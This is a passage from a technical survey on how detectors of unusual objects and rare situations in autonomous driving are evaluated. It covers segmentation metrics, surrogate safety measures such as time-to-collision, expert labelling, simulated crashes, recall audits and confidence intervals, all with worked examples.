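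Instance AP penalises merged objects, unlike the component scores. In the earlier example, a detector flags two 100-pixel objects as one region, and both count as found by their sIoU. Instance AP uses the ordinary IoU, which is 100 / 202, or 0.495, for each object, just below the lowest limit. The prediction therefore matches neither object, which gives two misses, one false alarm and a score of 0.

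If the objects had 320 and 100 pixels and touched, the merged region would have an IoU of 320 / 420, or 0.76, with the larger one. The larger object would count as found at six of the ten IoU limits and the smaller one at none. With half the objects found and no false alarms, AP would be 50% at those six limits and zero at the other four, so instance AP would be 30%.

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *SAFe*. Their detector estimates how likely the features in each part of the image are, given the known classes. It then uses SAM3, a newer version of the Segment Anything Model, to turn these estimates into outlined objects. The table compares its instance AP with that of two earlier methods.

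| | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mask2Anomaly** | 11.7% | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| **UGainS** | 27.1% | 11.4% | 27.2% |
| **SAFe** | 32.6% | 17.7% | 41.7% |

On RoadObstacle21, SAFe's pixel AP is 95.5%, more than twice its instance AP. Part of the gap comes from instance AP's strict overlap limits, since SAFe's AP50, which requires only 50% overlap, is 66.7%. Small objects are also harder to detect. In *OoDIS*, UGainS had an instance AP of 34.4% for objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels but 8.5% for smaller ones.

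SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 200 metres in that time, so the method currently suits only recorded data.

### Sorting unknown objects into categories

The PANIC benchmark by Sodano and colleagues also labels the class of each unknown object. Its 800 images from Bonn contain 4,029 objects in 58 classes that Cityscapes doesn't cover. The validation images include objects such as rubbish bins, which appear in the unlabelled parts of Cityscapes. The test images contain different classes, including electric scooters, forklifts and recumbent bicycles. The researchers removed images without unknown objects, so PANIC can't measure false alarms in entirely ordinary scenes.

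In "open-set panoptic segmentation", a detector only has to outline each unknown object. The whole known area counts as a single region, so confusing a car with a truck doesn't affect PQ. "Open-world panoptic segmentation" also requires sorting the objects into categories that stay the same from image to image. The detector doesn't have to name the categories, and the evaluator matches each one to the true class it shares the most pixels with.

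Two further scores show how well the sorting worked:

- Homogeneity = the share of a discovered category's pixels that belong to its most common true class
- Completeness = the largest share of a true class's pixels that ended up in one discovered category

A detector can easily maximise either score while doing poorly on the other. When Delić and colleagues tried DBSCAN, a standard grouping method, on the validation images, it put all the objects into one category, which gave 100% completeness but only 27% homogeneity.

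On the test images, SAFe has a PQ of 62.0% in the open-set task, against 52.9% for Prior2Former and 21.6% for Sodano and colleagues' own detector, Con2MAV. In the open-world task, SAFe's PQ of 50.3% is twice Con2MAV's 25.1%, but its mean IoU over the unknown categories is lower than Con2MAV's, at 15.2% against 20.2%. The rankings can differ because PQ is calculated over objects and IoU over pixels.

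### Scoring known and unknown classes together

A vehicle has to give each pixel or point one label, either a known class or "unknown". Shoeb and colleagues note that researchers usually test recognition of known classes and detection of unknown objects on different datasets, because they lack benchmarks with both kinds of label. A detector can then score well at finding unknown objects even if its false alarms would overwrite the labels of pedestrians that the segmentation network had recognised.

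DriveOSS tests both abilities on the same scans. A network first assigns a known class to every point. Wherever the anomaly score exceeds a threshold, "unknown" replaces that class. The evaluator then calculates an open IoU for each known class:

open IoU = correct points / (correct points + missed points + wrongly included points)

This is the ordinary IoU formula, except that a point on a person counts as missed if the detector flags it as unknown, and a point on an unknown object counts as wrongly included if it keeps the label "person".

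Suppose 1,000 points belong to people. The network labels 800 of them correctly and misses 200. It also labels 100 points on cars and 100 points on a fallen mannequin as "person". The ordinary IoU leaves out the mannequin because it is an unknown object:

IoU = 800 / (800 + 200 + 100) = 73%

The anomaly detector then flags 60 of the mannequin's points, but also 160 of the correctly labelled points on people. That leaves 640 correct points, 360 missed ones and 140 wrongly included ones:

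open IoU = 640 / (640 + 360 + 140) = 56%

Yan and colleagues set each threshold to detect 95% of the unknown points in the validation scans, then kept it fixed for the test. This is more realistic than choosing thresholds with the test labels, but it still requires labelled unknown objects.

LIDO had the best result. Its mean IoU on the known classes was 41.0% without the anomaly detector, and its mean open IoU was 23.0%. Its IoU for unknown objects was 1.07%, which means that of all the points that were flagged as unknown or belonged to unknown objects, about 1 in 100 was both.

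ISSU, a camera benchmark that Laskar and colleagues presented in 2025, also has test labels for both known and unknown classes. Detectors are trained on ISSU's own training set for the "in-domain" test and on Cityscapes for the "cross-domain" test, so the difference in results shows how well they cope with unfamiliar surroundings. On the static subset of road obstacles, RbA's FPR95 rises from 1.7% in-domain to 68.9% cross-domain, while SAFe's rises only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

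ISSU's metrics include recall at a 5% false positive rate, which measures how much the detector finds at a fixed rate of false alarms. This suits a developer who has to limit false alarms, but 5% is high because it would allow about 39,000 falsely flagged road pixels in the two-million-pixel image from earlier.

ISSU also calculates open IoU at two thresholds, one that gives 95% recall and one that gives a 5% false positive rate. The table shows in-domain results from Delić and colleagues for the temporal subset of road anomalies.

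| Method | AP | FPR95 | Mean IoU, known classes only | Open IoU at 95% recall | Open IoU at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 23.6% | 24.7% | 57.8% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| UNO | 30.4% | 89.7% | 59.0% | 9.8% | 55.2% |
| SAFe | 54.2% | 19.0% | 56.7% | 17.3% | 37.8% |

SAFe is the best of the three at finding anomalies by both AP and FPR95. But at a 5% false positive rate, it loses almost 19 points of mean IoU on the known classes, while PEBAL loses only about two.

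Mean IoU gives every class equal weight, so the same number of false alarms can lower it much more when they fall on small classes. False alarms on 5% of all normal pixels would hardly affect the road class if they were spread over the road, but the same number could cover every traffic sign and pole. SAFe suppresses alarms on road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, so its remaining false alarms probably fall mostly on the smaller classes. AP and FPR95 don't reflect which classes the false alarms fall on, because they treat all normal pixels alike.

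### What training for unknown objects costs

Known-class accuracy can also drop before anyone sets a threshold. Outlier exposure usually retrains the segmentation network itself, and training it to respond to unknown objects can make it worse at recognizing known ones.

Shoeb and colleagues found that maximized entropy lowered mean IoU by 1.6 points and RbA lowered it by 2.5, similar to the loss of about 2 points in their DINOv2 experiment. They consider such losses highly undesirable in practice, because a vehicle meets known objects far more often than unknown ones. A small drop in the mean can also hide a large loss in one class. With 19 classes, the mean would fall 2 points if one class lost 38 points and the others stayed the same.

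Even without outlier exposure, training a model to detect unknown objects can make it less accurate on known classes. Sodano and colleagues trained Con2MAV with and without its components for unknown objects. Its mean IoU on the known classes of Cityscapes was 68.3% with them and 71.1% without.

The largest loss appears in the STU experiments, where the void classifier learned an additional class for unlabelled objects. With this class, the network's PQ on the known classes of SemanticKITTI fell from 60.7% to 48.0%. On the researchers' own scans without unknown objects, PQ fell from 52.7% to 27.0%, and for cars alone from 81.0% to 23.9%. The same void classifier has the second-best PQ in the table of unknown-object results.

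UEM avoids this problem because its added module leaves the segmentation network unchanged. But if the vehicle's software replaces the predicted class with an alarm, a false alarm on a pedestrian still removes the label "person". Only a joint test such as open IoU would count that error.

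## How is a rare driving situation labelled?

The benchmarks described so far test whether a detector finds odd objects, but a situation can be odd even when every object in it is familiar. If a car reverses along a motorway, a network that labels all the car's pixels "car" is correct, and an annotator would draw the same mask around it as around any other car. A mask can't record the direction of travel, which is visible only over several frames.

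*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that an automated driving system can't predict. A label based on this definition would need to account for the object's relevance and location as well as its predictability. The relevant objects are limited to the eight Cityscapes classes of people and vehicles. A plane that suddenly enters the picture is hard to predict but irrelevant, and so is a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the vehicle's path. The proposed detector predicts each video frame from the previous ones. A large prediction error matters only if it coincides with a relevant object that will cross the vehicle's path.

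A pixel mask can give an object's class and help determine its location. But whether a movement is predictable depends on the prediction software, so the correct label could change with every update. A situation also has no natural beginning or end that could be marked the way an obstacle can be outlined. Researchers therefore use substitutes for ground truth, such as artificial data or developers' opinions.

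### Paths labelled normal or abnormal

The simplest substitute is a set of paths that somebody has already divided into normal and abnormal ones. Laxhammar and Falkman used such sets to test SHNN-CAD, a detector of unusual movement. For each point on a new path, the detector finds the nearest point on an earlier path, then takes the largest of these distances. The sum of the distances to the *k* most similar earlier paths is the anomaly score. The detector converts it into a *p*-value:

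*p* = number of paths that score at least as high, including the new one / number of all paths

If four of 999 earlier paths score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5 / 1,000, or 0.005. The detector raises an alarm if *p* is below a chosen threshold.

Guo and Bardera (2019) compare this detector with their improved version, *SHNN-CAD+*. One test uses 100 artificial datasets of 2,000 paths each, where each path has a 1% chance of being abnormal. The table shows the average results.

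| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHNN-CAD, strict threshold | 98.7% | 40.4% | 99.4% |
| SHNN-CAD, medium threshold | 87.2% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| SHNN-CAD, loose threshold | 50.2% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| SHNN-CAD+ | 88.4% | 89.6% | 99.8% |

Accuracy, the share of all paths classified correctly, is almost useless here. A detector that labelled every path normal would score about 99%, and the strict version of SHNN-CAD scores 99.4% although it misses most of the abnormal paths.

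Recorded data with labels is much scarcer. One set contains 238 paths from video recordings, only two of them abnormal, and every version that Guo and Bardera tried ranked those two highest. Another contains 325 aircraft paths, five of them abnormal, and every version ranked four of those in its top five. With so few abnormal cases, these sets can't show which detector is better.

The artificial labels are certain, because the software that generated the paths also determined which ones were abnormal. But "abnormal" here means only that a path doesn't follow a common route. SHNN-CAD also doesn't use the order of the points, so a car driving the wrong way along a normal lane has a distance of practically zero from the cars driving correctly. Guo and Bardera criticise this and compare only points at similar positions in the sequence. A test set without wrong-way drivers would not have revealed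 the fault. Rahmani and colleagues add that SHNN-CAD assesses each path separately and misses interactions. For example, two cars that move into the same gap from opposite sides may each follow a common path.

Other researchers insert artificial anomalies into real recordings, such as taxi journeys, because they lack ground truth. *MobilityDL* (2024) notes that the difficulty of the task then depends on how far the anomalies deviate from regular behaviour. The people who design the anomalies therefore control how hard the test is.

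Labels of this kind can also become outdated. A path that is unusual today may be normal once enough similar ones follow, for example after a road layout changes. SHNN-CAD+ therefore rechecks some of its earlier alarms, but a fixed test set can't reflect such changes.

### Near-crashes on real roads

Labels from near-crash records are more clearly connected to danger. Rahmani and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Osman and colleagues trained a detector on data from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The detector used speed, acceleration, pedal position and yaw rate (how quickly the car turns). The researchers held out 30% of the data for testing and measured precision and recall.

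*Crash and Near-Crash Prediction from Vehicle Kinematics Data* (Osman, Hajij and colleagues, 2018) reports an accuracy of around 90% for predictions one second ahead. It assumes that the vehicle's motion starts to change within a four-second "turbulence horizon" before a crash or near-crash.

Rarity would keep precision low, as it does for obstacle pixels. If one moment in a thousand preceded a near-crash and the detector correctly classified 90% of the dangerous moments and 90% of the normal ones, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

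Holding out 30% of the data tests whether a detector has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether the labels are suitable. If researchers find near-crashes by searching for hard braking, for instance, a detector that uses pedal positions can detect them easily, and near-crashes without hard braking are missing from the training and test data.

A near-crash is also not necessarily an edge case for an automated vehicle. When a driver looks at a phone and brakes late behind an ordinary queue, the danger comes from the driver's inattention. Participants in the European workshop on edge cases raised this objection to accident databases in general, arguing that humans cause most recorded accidents and that automated vehicles may have different edge cases (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021, *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*).

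### Time-to-collision as a label

A surrogate safety measure is a number that stands in for crash risk. Engineers can calculate it for every moment of a recording, so they don't have to wait for crashes or pay annotators. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction:

TTC = gap / closing speed

Suppose a car travels at 108 kilometres an hour (30 metres a second), 18 metres behind a truck travelling at 72 (20 metres a second). The closing speed is 10 metres a second, so the time to collision (TTC) is 18 / 10, or 1.8 seconds. Ke and colleagues, cited by Rahmani and colleagues, detected near misses between vehicles and pedestrians best with a TTC limit of 2 seconds. If the same limit applied to two vehicles, this moment would be labelled a near miss.

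The brake threat number (BTN) uses the same inputs differently. It is the braking a vehicle needs to avoid a collision, divided by the strongest braking it can achieve. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed and the driver reacts at once, the formula is:

BTN = closing speed² / (2 × gap × maximum braking)

The table assumes a maximum of 8 metres per second squared.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | BTN |
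|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car approaches a slower truck | 18 m | 10 m/s | 1.8 s | 0.35 |
| Car approaches a stationary vehicle | 75 m | 30 m/s | 2.5 s | 0.75 |
| Car follows another at the same speed | 5 m | 0 m/s | infinite | 0 |

A TTC limit of 2 seconds labels the truck as a near miss and the stationary vehicle as normal, although the stationary vehicle requires more than twice as much braking. In the third situation, a gap of 5 metres at 108 kilometres an hour leaves the driver a sixth of a second to react if the car in front brakes hard, yet both measures label it harmless.

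TTC can also change sharply. If the closing speed in the third situation rises from 1 to 3 metres a second, TTC falls from 5 seconds to 1.7. Åsljung and colleagues, also cited in the survey, preferred BTN because it was more stable over time. The label also depends on the chosen limit. One of the survey's examples for generating critical lane changes uses a TTC below 0.6 seconds, and under that limit the truck would count as normal.

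Such labels make the evaluation circular when the detector uses a similar formula. Suppose an evaluator labels every clip with a TTC below 2 seconds as an edge case, then tests a detector that raises an alarm when TTC falls below 2 seconds. Precision, recall and AUROC would all be 100%, but only because the label and the alarm come from the same calculation. The scores would stay perfect even if a sensor measured the gap wrongly, because the label and the alarm would both be wrong in the same way.

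The problem is less obvious when the formulas differ. A detector based on BTN would agree with TTC labels fairly often because both depend on gap and closing speed. A neural network that receives positions and speeds can learn to approximate TTC. But a detector that correctly flags a police officer waving traffic through a red light would be penalised for a false alarm, because nobody is about to collide.

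An evaluator can avoid this by taking the labels from information that the detector doesn't use. Ponn and colleagues offer a partial example with a complexity metric that combines BTN with the number of surrounding road users and the area hidden from the vehicle. Rahmani and colleagues report that Ponn's team showed that scenarios with high values were harder for an automated vehicle to handle. The vehicle's performance is a better check than another formula, though it makes the result specific to that vehicle. Another complexity metric in the survey is supported by only three examples, which its developers judged by eye.

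### Asking people

People can recognise a strange situation without a formula. Ryan and colleagues modelled the normal range of steering angles and speeds for each stretch of road, calculated anomaly scores for test drives and then looked through the drives for relevant abnormal events. Rahmani and colleagues note that this brings human judgement into the evaluation but lacks clear criteria. A reviewer who knows that a drive has a high score may also find an event to explain it. One reviewer could count a swerve around a parked van as a correct detection, while another could count it as a false alarm. The model doesn't consider surrounding vehicles, so its score can't show which reviewer is right.

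Sonntag and colleagues ran a more careful test of their motorway detector. They selected the 15 segments with the highest anomaly scores, leaving out two data errors, one of which was a car that appeared to drive backwards at high speed. They added ten random segments for comparison. In the first stage, 21 developers of automated vehicles watched all 25 as short overhead videos and rated each from "normal" to "very unusual". The researchers did not use the term "edge case" at this stage, to avoid influencing the answers.

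The developers mostly rated the random segments as fairly normal. Their ratings of the 15 high-scoring segments were spread almost evenly across the scale. The detector therefore finds segments that look more unusual than a random selection, though the developers considered some of them normal.

In the second stage, the researchers asked whether at least one of the 25 segments was an edge case. About 80% of the developers said yes. Around half mentioned the same segment, in which a car crosses several lanes and a solid line before stopping on the hard shoulder. Rahmani and colleagues summarise the survey as expert ratings of unusualness and relevance, but the developers did not rate the relevance of each segment. Precision can't be calculated from the answers because they don't show how many of the 15 were edge cases.

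The study also reports no measure of agreement between the developers, so the even spread of ratings is hard to interpret. All 21 might have agreed that some segments were normal and others very unusual, or they might have disagreed about every segment. The average rating would be a usable label only if they had agreed, because otherwise there was no common answer for it to represent.

A simple percentage of agreement would not be enough for rare cases. Suppose two experts each label 10 of 100 clips as edge cases, but only five are the same clips. They agree on those five and on 85 normal clips, which is 90% agreement. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

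kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement 0. The experts in this example agree on far less than "90%" suggests.

Developers are sensible judges because they know which situations their designs cover, but the survey videos showed only movements and lane markings from above. A judge who can't see rain or a low sun might call a difficult situation normal. Sonntag and colleagues also think their 100,000 segments are highly unlikely to contain many clear edge cases, since the recordings include no accidents. Their survey didn't cover low-scoring segments beyond the ten random ones, so it can't show how many edge cases the detector missed.

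### Crashes in simulation

A simulator can test whether a situation causes trouble for a vehicle. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) used one to create difficult motorway situations in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. In their baseline simulation, the surrounding vehicles behaved like drivers in a large set of real recordings. In the other, a neural network controlled the vehicle nearest to the test car. The network learned by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for crashing into the test car and −1 if the surrounding vehicles crashed into each other.

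The crash rate rose from about one in a million to 28.6%. The paper describes this as about a 3-million-fold increase, but its figures give about 286,000-fold. When the researchers replaced the test car's driving software with a different model, the crash rate was 10%. The situations were therefore much less dangerous, though still dangerous, for a vehicle that the network had not trained against.

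These crash rates describe the whole simulation, before Sun and colleagues selected any "valuable" cases, but Rahmani and colleagues present them as validation of the selected cases. Sun and colleagues collected around 50,000 generated crashes, described each by features such as the distance and speed difference between the two vehicles, and grouped similar ones. They counted typical examples of each group and outliers as valuable. Since all the cases they selected from were crashes, crash rates can't show whether the selection was any good.

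The network was rewarded for causing crashes, so the high crash rate mainly shows that the training worked. In most of the generated cases, the test car was driving straight ahead when another vehicle drove into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some crashes were unavoidable. A crash that no driver or software could have prevented doesn't point to a flaw in the test car, so a useful label would also require evidence that a better vehicle could have avoided the collision.

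To make the cases more realistic, the researchers ran a second version in which the attacking vehicle could take only actions that real drivers had taken in the same state. This version produced aggressive cut-ins and collisions between two cars changing into the same lane. These cases are more believable, and some showed that the test car was poor at avoiding sideways collisions. But the rule limits each action separately, so a sequence of allowed actions can still be very unlikely. If five successive actions each have a probability of 1%, the whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion.

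The same crash can also be typical or rare depending on how long before it the clip begins. When Sun and colleagues compared only the last one or two time steps before each crash, a few cases stood out from the rest. With 15 time steps, nearly all cases were so scattered that it was hard to tell a majority from a minority.

### Criteria from experts

Experts can also define in advance what should count as an edge case, even if it has never appeared in a recording. Rahmani and colleagues divide this work into three steps:

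1. Experts collect factors that could make a situation difficult, for example from traffic rules, crash causes or known weaknesses of a sensor.
2. They describe the situation in a formal language, so that software can search for it in a database.
3. They decide whether it qualifies as an edge case, based on exposure (how often it occurs) and severity (how bad the consequences could be).

Situations with low exposure and high severity are the main candidates for edge cases. At the European workshop, Benoit Vanholme of BMW added controllability as a criterion. Severity need not be the deciding factor, because participants also considered it a problem if a vehicle stops and can't continue. Confusing road markings at a construction site could cause such a stop without endangering anyone.

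Experts often combine several "triggering conditions". The survey gives this example:

- rain of at least 20 millimetres an hour
- a curve with a radius of at most 100 metres
- a speed of at least 100 kilometres an hour
- the third vehicle ahead braking at 3 metres per second squared or more

Like the formulas in Saxena and colleagues' catalogue, these conditions are easy to check and understand, but the numbers still need scrutiny. The sideways acceleration in a curve is speed² / radius, which at 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres a second) and a radius of 100 metres is 7.7 metres per second squared. That is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road and probably beyond it in heavy rain, so the car would likely slide off the road whether or not the third vehicle braked.

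The example shows how easily experts can produce what Rahmani and colleagues call imaginary edge cases. Another in the survey is an intersection with the speed limits and dimensions of a motorway. If a test set includes such a case, a detector that does not flag it will be scored as having missed an edge case, even though it has missed nothing real.

Statistics can replace some of the guesswork. Nakamura and colleagues fitted probability distributions to recorded lane changes and treated the range covering 99% of the distribution as "reasonably foreseeable", so what counts as rare depends on the percentage chosen. The method also assumes that the parameters are independent, although the speed difference a driver accepts when changing lanes may well depend on the size of the gap. De Gelder and Op den Camp proposed an alternative that doesn't need this assumption.

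### Checking the criteria against real traffic

One clear recording from the field is enough to confirm that a case is real, but it is much harder to show that a case is imaginary. If a developer searches 10 million kilometres of driving for a combination of conditions and finds nothing, the situation may still occur. Assuming such events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the true rate could be as high as about three per 10 million kilometres, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none. The fleet of 10,000 robotaxis from the first section covers a billion kilometres a year, so it could meet the situation up to about 300 times a year. To show with the same confidence that the fleet would meet it less than once a year, the developer would need 3 billion kilometres without an example.

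Multiplying the frequencies of the separate conditions is quicker but can be badly wrong. If 1% of driving takes place in heavy rain and 1% at high speed on curved roads, the product is one in 10,000. The real frequency would be lower if drivers slow down in the rain. For conditions that tend to occur together, such as darkness and tired drivers, the real frequency would be higher than the product.

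Crash databases offer another check. Kalisvaart and colleagues report that a German project labelled more than 12,000 accidents in the GIDAS database with the factors that made them critical, and that edge cases stood out as combinations of factors. Crash records show that a combination has occurred and had serious consequences, but not how often it passed without a crash, so they are better evidence of severity than of exposure. The recorded crashes are also mostly between human drivers.

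Using crashes of automated vehicles avoids that last problem. Moradloo and colleagues grouped crashes that companies had reported to the American road safety authority, NHTSA, to look for edge cases. Rahmani and colleagues report that Moradloo's team concluded that edge cases often involve another road user doing something illegal or an uncommon obstacle. In such a collection, an algorithm forms the groups and researchers decide which ones count as edge cases. The data exclude situations that the vehicle handled badly but without a collision.

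## How are missed cases counted when nobody knows how many exist?

In the invented example with 10,000 driving clips, the detector found 80 of 100 edge cases. An engineer searching a real log wouldn't know there were 100. Watching the 200 flagged clips is enough to calculate precision, but recall also depends on the missed cases, which are somewhere among the 9,800 clips that nobody has watched. A fleet's log may contain millions of unwatched clips.

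### Checking only the flagged clips

The easiest figure to obtain is precision at *k*, the share of real edge cases among the *k* highest-scoring clips. It takes only *k* reviews and is accurate as long as the reviewers judge correctly. But if a log contains 1,000 edge cases and the top 100 clips are all real ones, precision at 100 is perfect even though the engineer has found only a tenth of the cases.

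*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision for a dataset of 20,000 clips from Motional's vehicles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of front-camera clips from 1 to 10. Experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them as rare or challenging scenarios. This percentage doesn't measure how many such scenarios were missed, because it doesn't depend on how many were among the clips rated 4 or lower.

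The selection rule may also miss some of the most useful clips, those in which the vehicle failed to detect a hazard and drove on. A clip qualified only if something unusual changed the vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it brake.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) has a similar limit. It ranks scenes by how rarely the things in their written descriptions occur across several datasets, then selects 1,000 scenes after manual checks. An object that the descriptions leave out can't raise a scene's rank.

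### Auditing the clips nobody watched

To estimate recall, somebody has to look at clips that the detector didn't flag. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the method for document searches, in which people assess random samples of both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents and the results are scaled up.

Suppose the 9,800 unflagged clips contain 20 missed cases, and the engineer audits 500 of those clips. Each missed case found in the audit represents 9,800 / 500, or about 20, missed cases among all the unflagged clips.

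| Missed cases in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated total of missed cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 39 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 59 or more | 58% or less |

The true recall is 80%, but the most likely estimates range from 67% to 100%. The estimates are slightly too high on average, at about 83%, because the number of misses is in the denominator of recall.

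An upper limit is more informative than an estimate of zero. The reasoning is the same as for the unsuccessful search of 10 million kilometres in the previous section. If *n* random clips contain no missed cases, the 95% upper limit for their share among all unflagged clips is the *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 5%, or approximately:

*p* = 3 / *n*

With 500 clean clips, *p* could still be 0.6%, which would mean 59 missed cases and a recall of only 58%.

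Large logs need far bigger audits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged clip in 100,000 is a missed case, an audit must check about 300,000 clips and find no missed cases. If each clip lasts ten seconds, watching them takes 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. After such an audit, ten million unflagged clips could contain 100 missed cases. If the detector had found 100 real cases, its recall could be as low as 50%.

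If the audit found one missed case, the upper limit would rise from 100 to about 158. Reviewers can also overlook edge cases. If they recognise only four out of five, the upper limit after an audit that finds none is 125 missed cases instead of 100.

Even one in 100,000 is not especially rare by the standards of road safety. At 50 kilometres an hour, a ten-second clip covers 139 metres, so one missed case in 100,000 clips is about one every 14,000 kilometres. ARCADE cites German statistics of one accident with material damage every 300,000 kilometres and one fatal accident every 226 million. The ten million clips cover about 1.4 million kilometres, which the fleet of 10,000 robotaxis from the first section would drive in half a day.

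These calculations assume that the audited clips are a random sample and that their results are independent. Twenty clips from the same drive through the same roadworks provide less information than twenty from different drives. Clips that engineers have already reviewed for training cannot replace a random sample either. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) explains that developers choose training examples they expect to improve the model, whereas good sampling for evaluation concentrates on data where the model's performance is most uncertain.

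### Stratified samples, planted cases and pooled finds

Stratified sampling uses the detector's own scores to direct the audit. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for estimating how many forbidden comments a platform overlooks. A classifier sorts the comments into groups, people check a random sample from each group, and the results are combined according to group size:

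estimated miss rate = Σ (group's share of all unflagged clips × miss rate in its sample)

A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final decision on every sampled item. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of such an estimate as the sum of the groups' variances, each multiplied by the square of the group's share.

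Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged clips scored just below the threshold and contain 18 of the 20 missed cases, while the other 9,000 contain two. With 500 clips drawn at random from all 9,800, the estimated number of missed cases has a standard deviation of 19. Drawing 250 from each group instead reduces it to about 10.

The upper limit doesn't improve in the same way. There is a 95% chance that the 250 clips from the low-scoring group contain neither of its two missed cases. If so, the engineer could conclude only that the group has fewer than about 108 missed cases. Stratification therefore works well for cases the detector narrowly misses, but not for those it scores like ordinary driving.

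Engineers can avoid searching for misses by planting known edge cases in the log and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 180 out of 200, recall on the planted cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. This takes far less work than watching 300,000 clips, but it assumes that the planted cases are as hard to find as the natural ones. Engineers can plant only situations they know or can imagine, and a simulated clip may stand out for the same reasons as an object pasted into a photograph.

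With pooling, the engineer runs several detectors and treats all their confirmed finds as the complete set. Any case that every detector misses is left out, so recall comes out too high. The overlap between two detectors can provide a correction:

estimated total = finds of A × finds of B / finds of both

If detector A finds 80 cases, detector B finds 60 and both find the same 48, the estimated total is 100. This is right if B is as likely to find a case that A missed as one that A found. However, detectors often have similar weaknesses. If the true total is 100 but the overlap is 56, the formula gives only 86. A's recall would appear to be 93% instead of 80%, and using only the 84 cases found by either detector as the total would give 95%. A camera detector and one that analyses vehicle movements are a better pair than two networks trained on the same images, although darkness or heavy rain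 could still affect both.

### How precise is a benchmark score?

A benchmark has labels for everything it counts, so recall is easy to calculate. But the test set is still only a sample of what a vehicle could meet. Suppose a detector finds 369 of the 388 components in RoadObstacle21, or 95.1%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion *r* measured on *n* cases, is:

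[*r* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*² / *n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 369 out of 388, this gives 92.5% to 96.8%. Even a detector that found all 388 could have a true miss rate of up to about 0.8%.

The formula assumes that the components are independent. But according to Chan and colleagues, they come from only 31 obstacle types in eight scenes. A detector that overlooks one sleigh will probably overlook others, and a wet road surface may cause several misses at once. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

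effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of components in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Nobody has published a value of ρ for this case, but a modest value of 0.2 illustrates the effect.

| Grouping | Components per group | Effective *n* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 1 | 388 | 92.5% to 96.8% |
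| 31 obstacle types | 12.5 | 117 | 90% to 98% |
| 8 scenes | 48.5 | 37 | 83% to 99% |

Adding a ninth scene would help narrow the interval, but photographing the same sleigh again would hardly change it. None of these intervals accounts for kinds of obstacles or roads that the benchmark's creators didn't consider.

Small differences between detectors are also uncertain. Suppose a second detector finds 361 components, eight fewer than the first. Since both processed the same images, only the components that one found and the other missed matter to the comparison. If the first alone found 12 and the second alone found four, equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, even if all components were independent.

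### Searching logs with a written description

Many newer tools let an engineer search the log by typing a description, such as "bicycle passing between bus and construction barrier". *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026) measured recall for this kind of search on a log small enough to label, the 1,000 recordings in the Argoverse 2 Sensor dataset, which are each 15 to 20 seconds long.

The team wrote 28 small functions, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "near". A language model combined them into programs and described each program in words. If a program captures its description correctly, running it on the labelled movements of all road users finds every match in the 1,000 recordings. The automatic process succeeded about 70% of the time, so people spent 200 hours checking and correcting the definitions. One program for "car following a bicyclist" also matched cars and bicycles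 travelling in opposite directions.

People also looked through the validation and test videos for events that the functions couldn't express. But for the generated descriptions, they watched the clips that the programs had matched. This makes false matches easier to find than missed events, so the labels may also be incomplete.

The resulting benchmark contains 8,000 pairs in which the description matches the recording and 2,000 in which it doesn't. A tool has to decide whether the described situation occurs, when it occurs and which road users it involves, as Argoverse's *AV2 2025 Scenario Mining Challenge Announcement* (2025) explains. The main score, HOTA-Temporal, combines all of this. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, give the formula:

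HOTA = mean of √(DetA × AssA) over 19 location thresholds

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and false ones. AssA measures whether the tool follows the same road user throughout. A detection more than two metres from the true position can't count as correct.

Suppose a car is visible for ten seconds and turns right for three of them. If a tool answers the query "car turning right" by marking the car for all ten seconds, DetA and AssA are both 30%, and so is HOTA-Temporal. A second score, HOTA-Track, ignores errors in start and end times, so it would be 100%.

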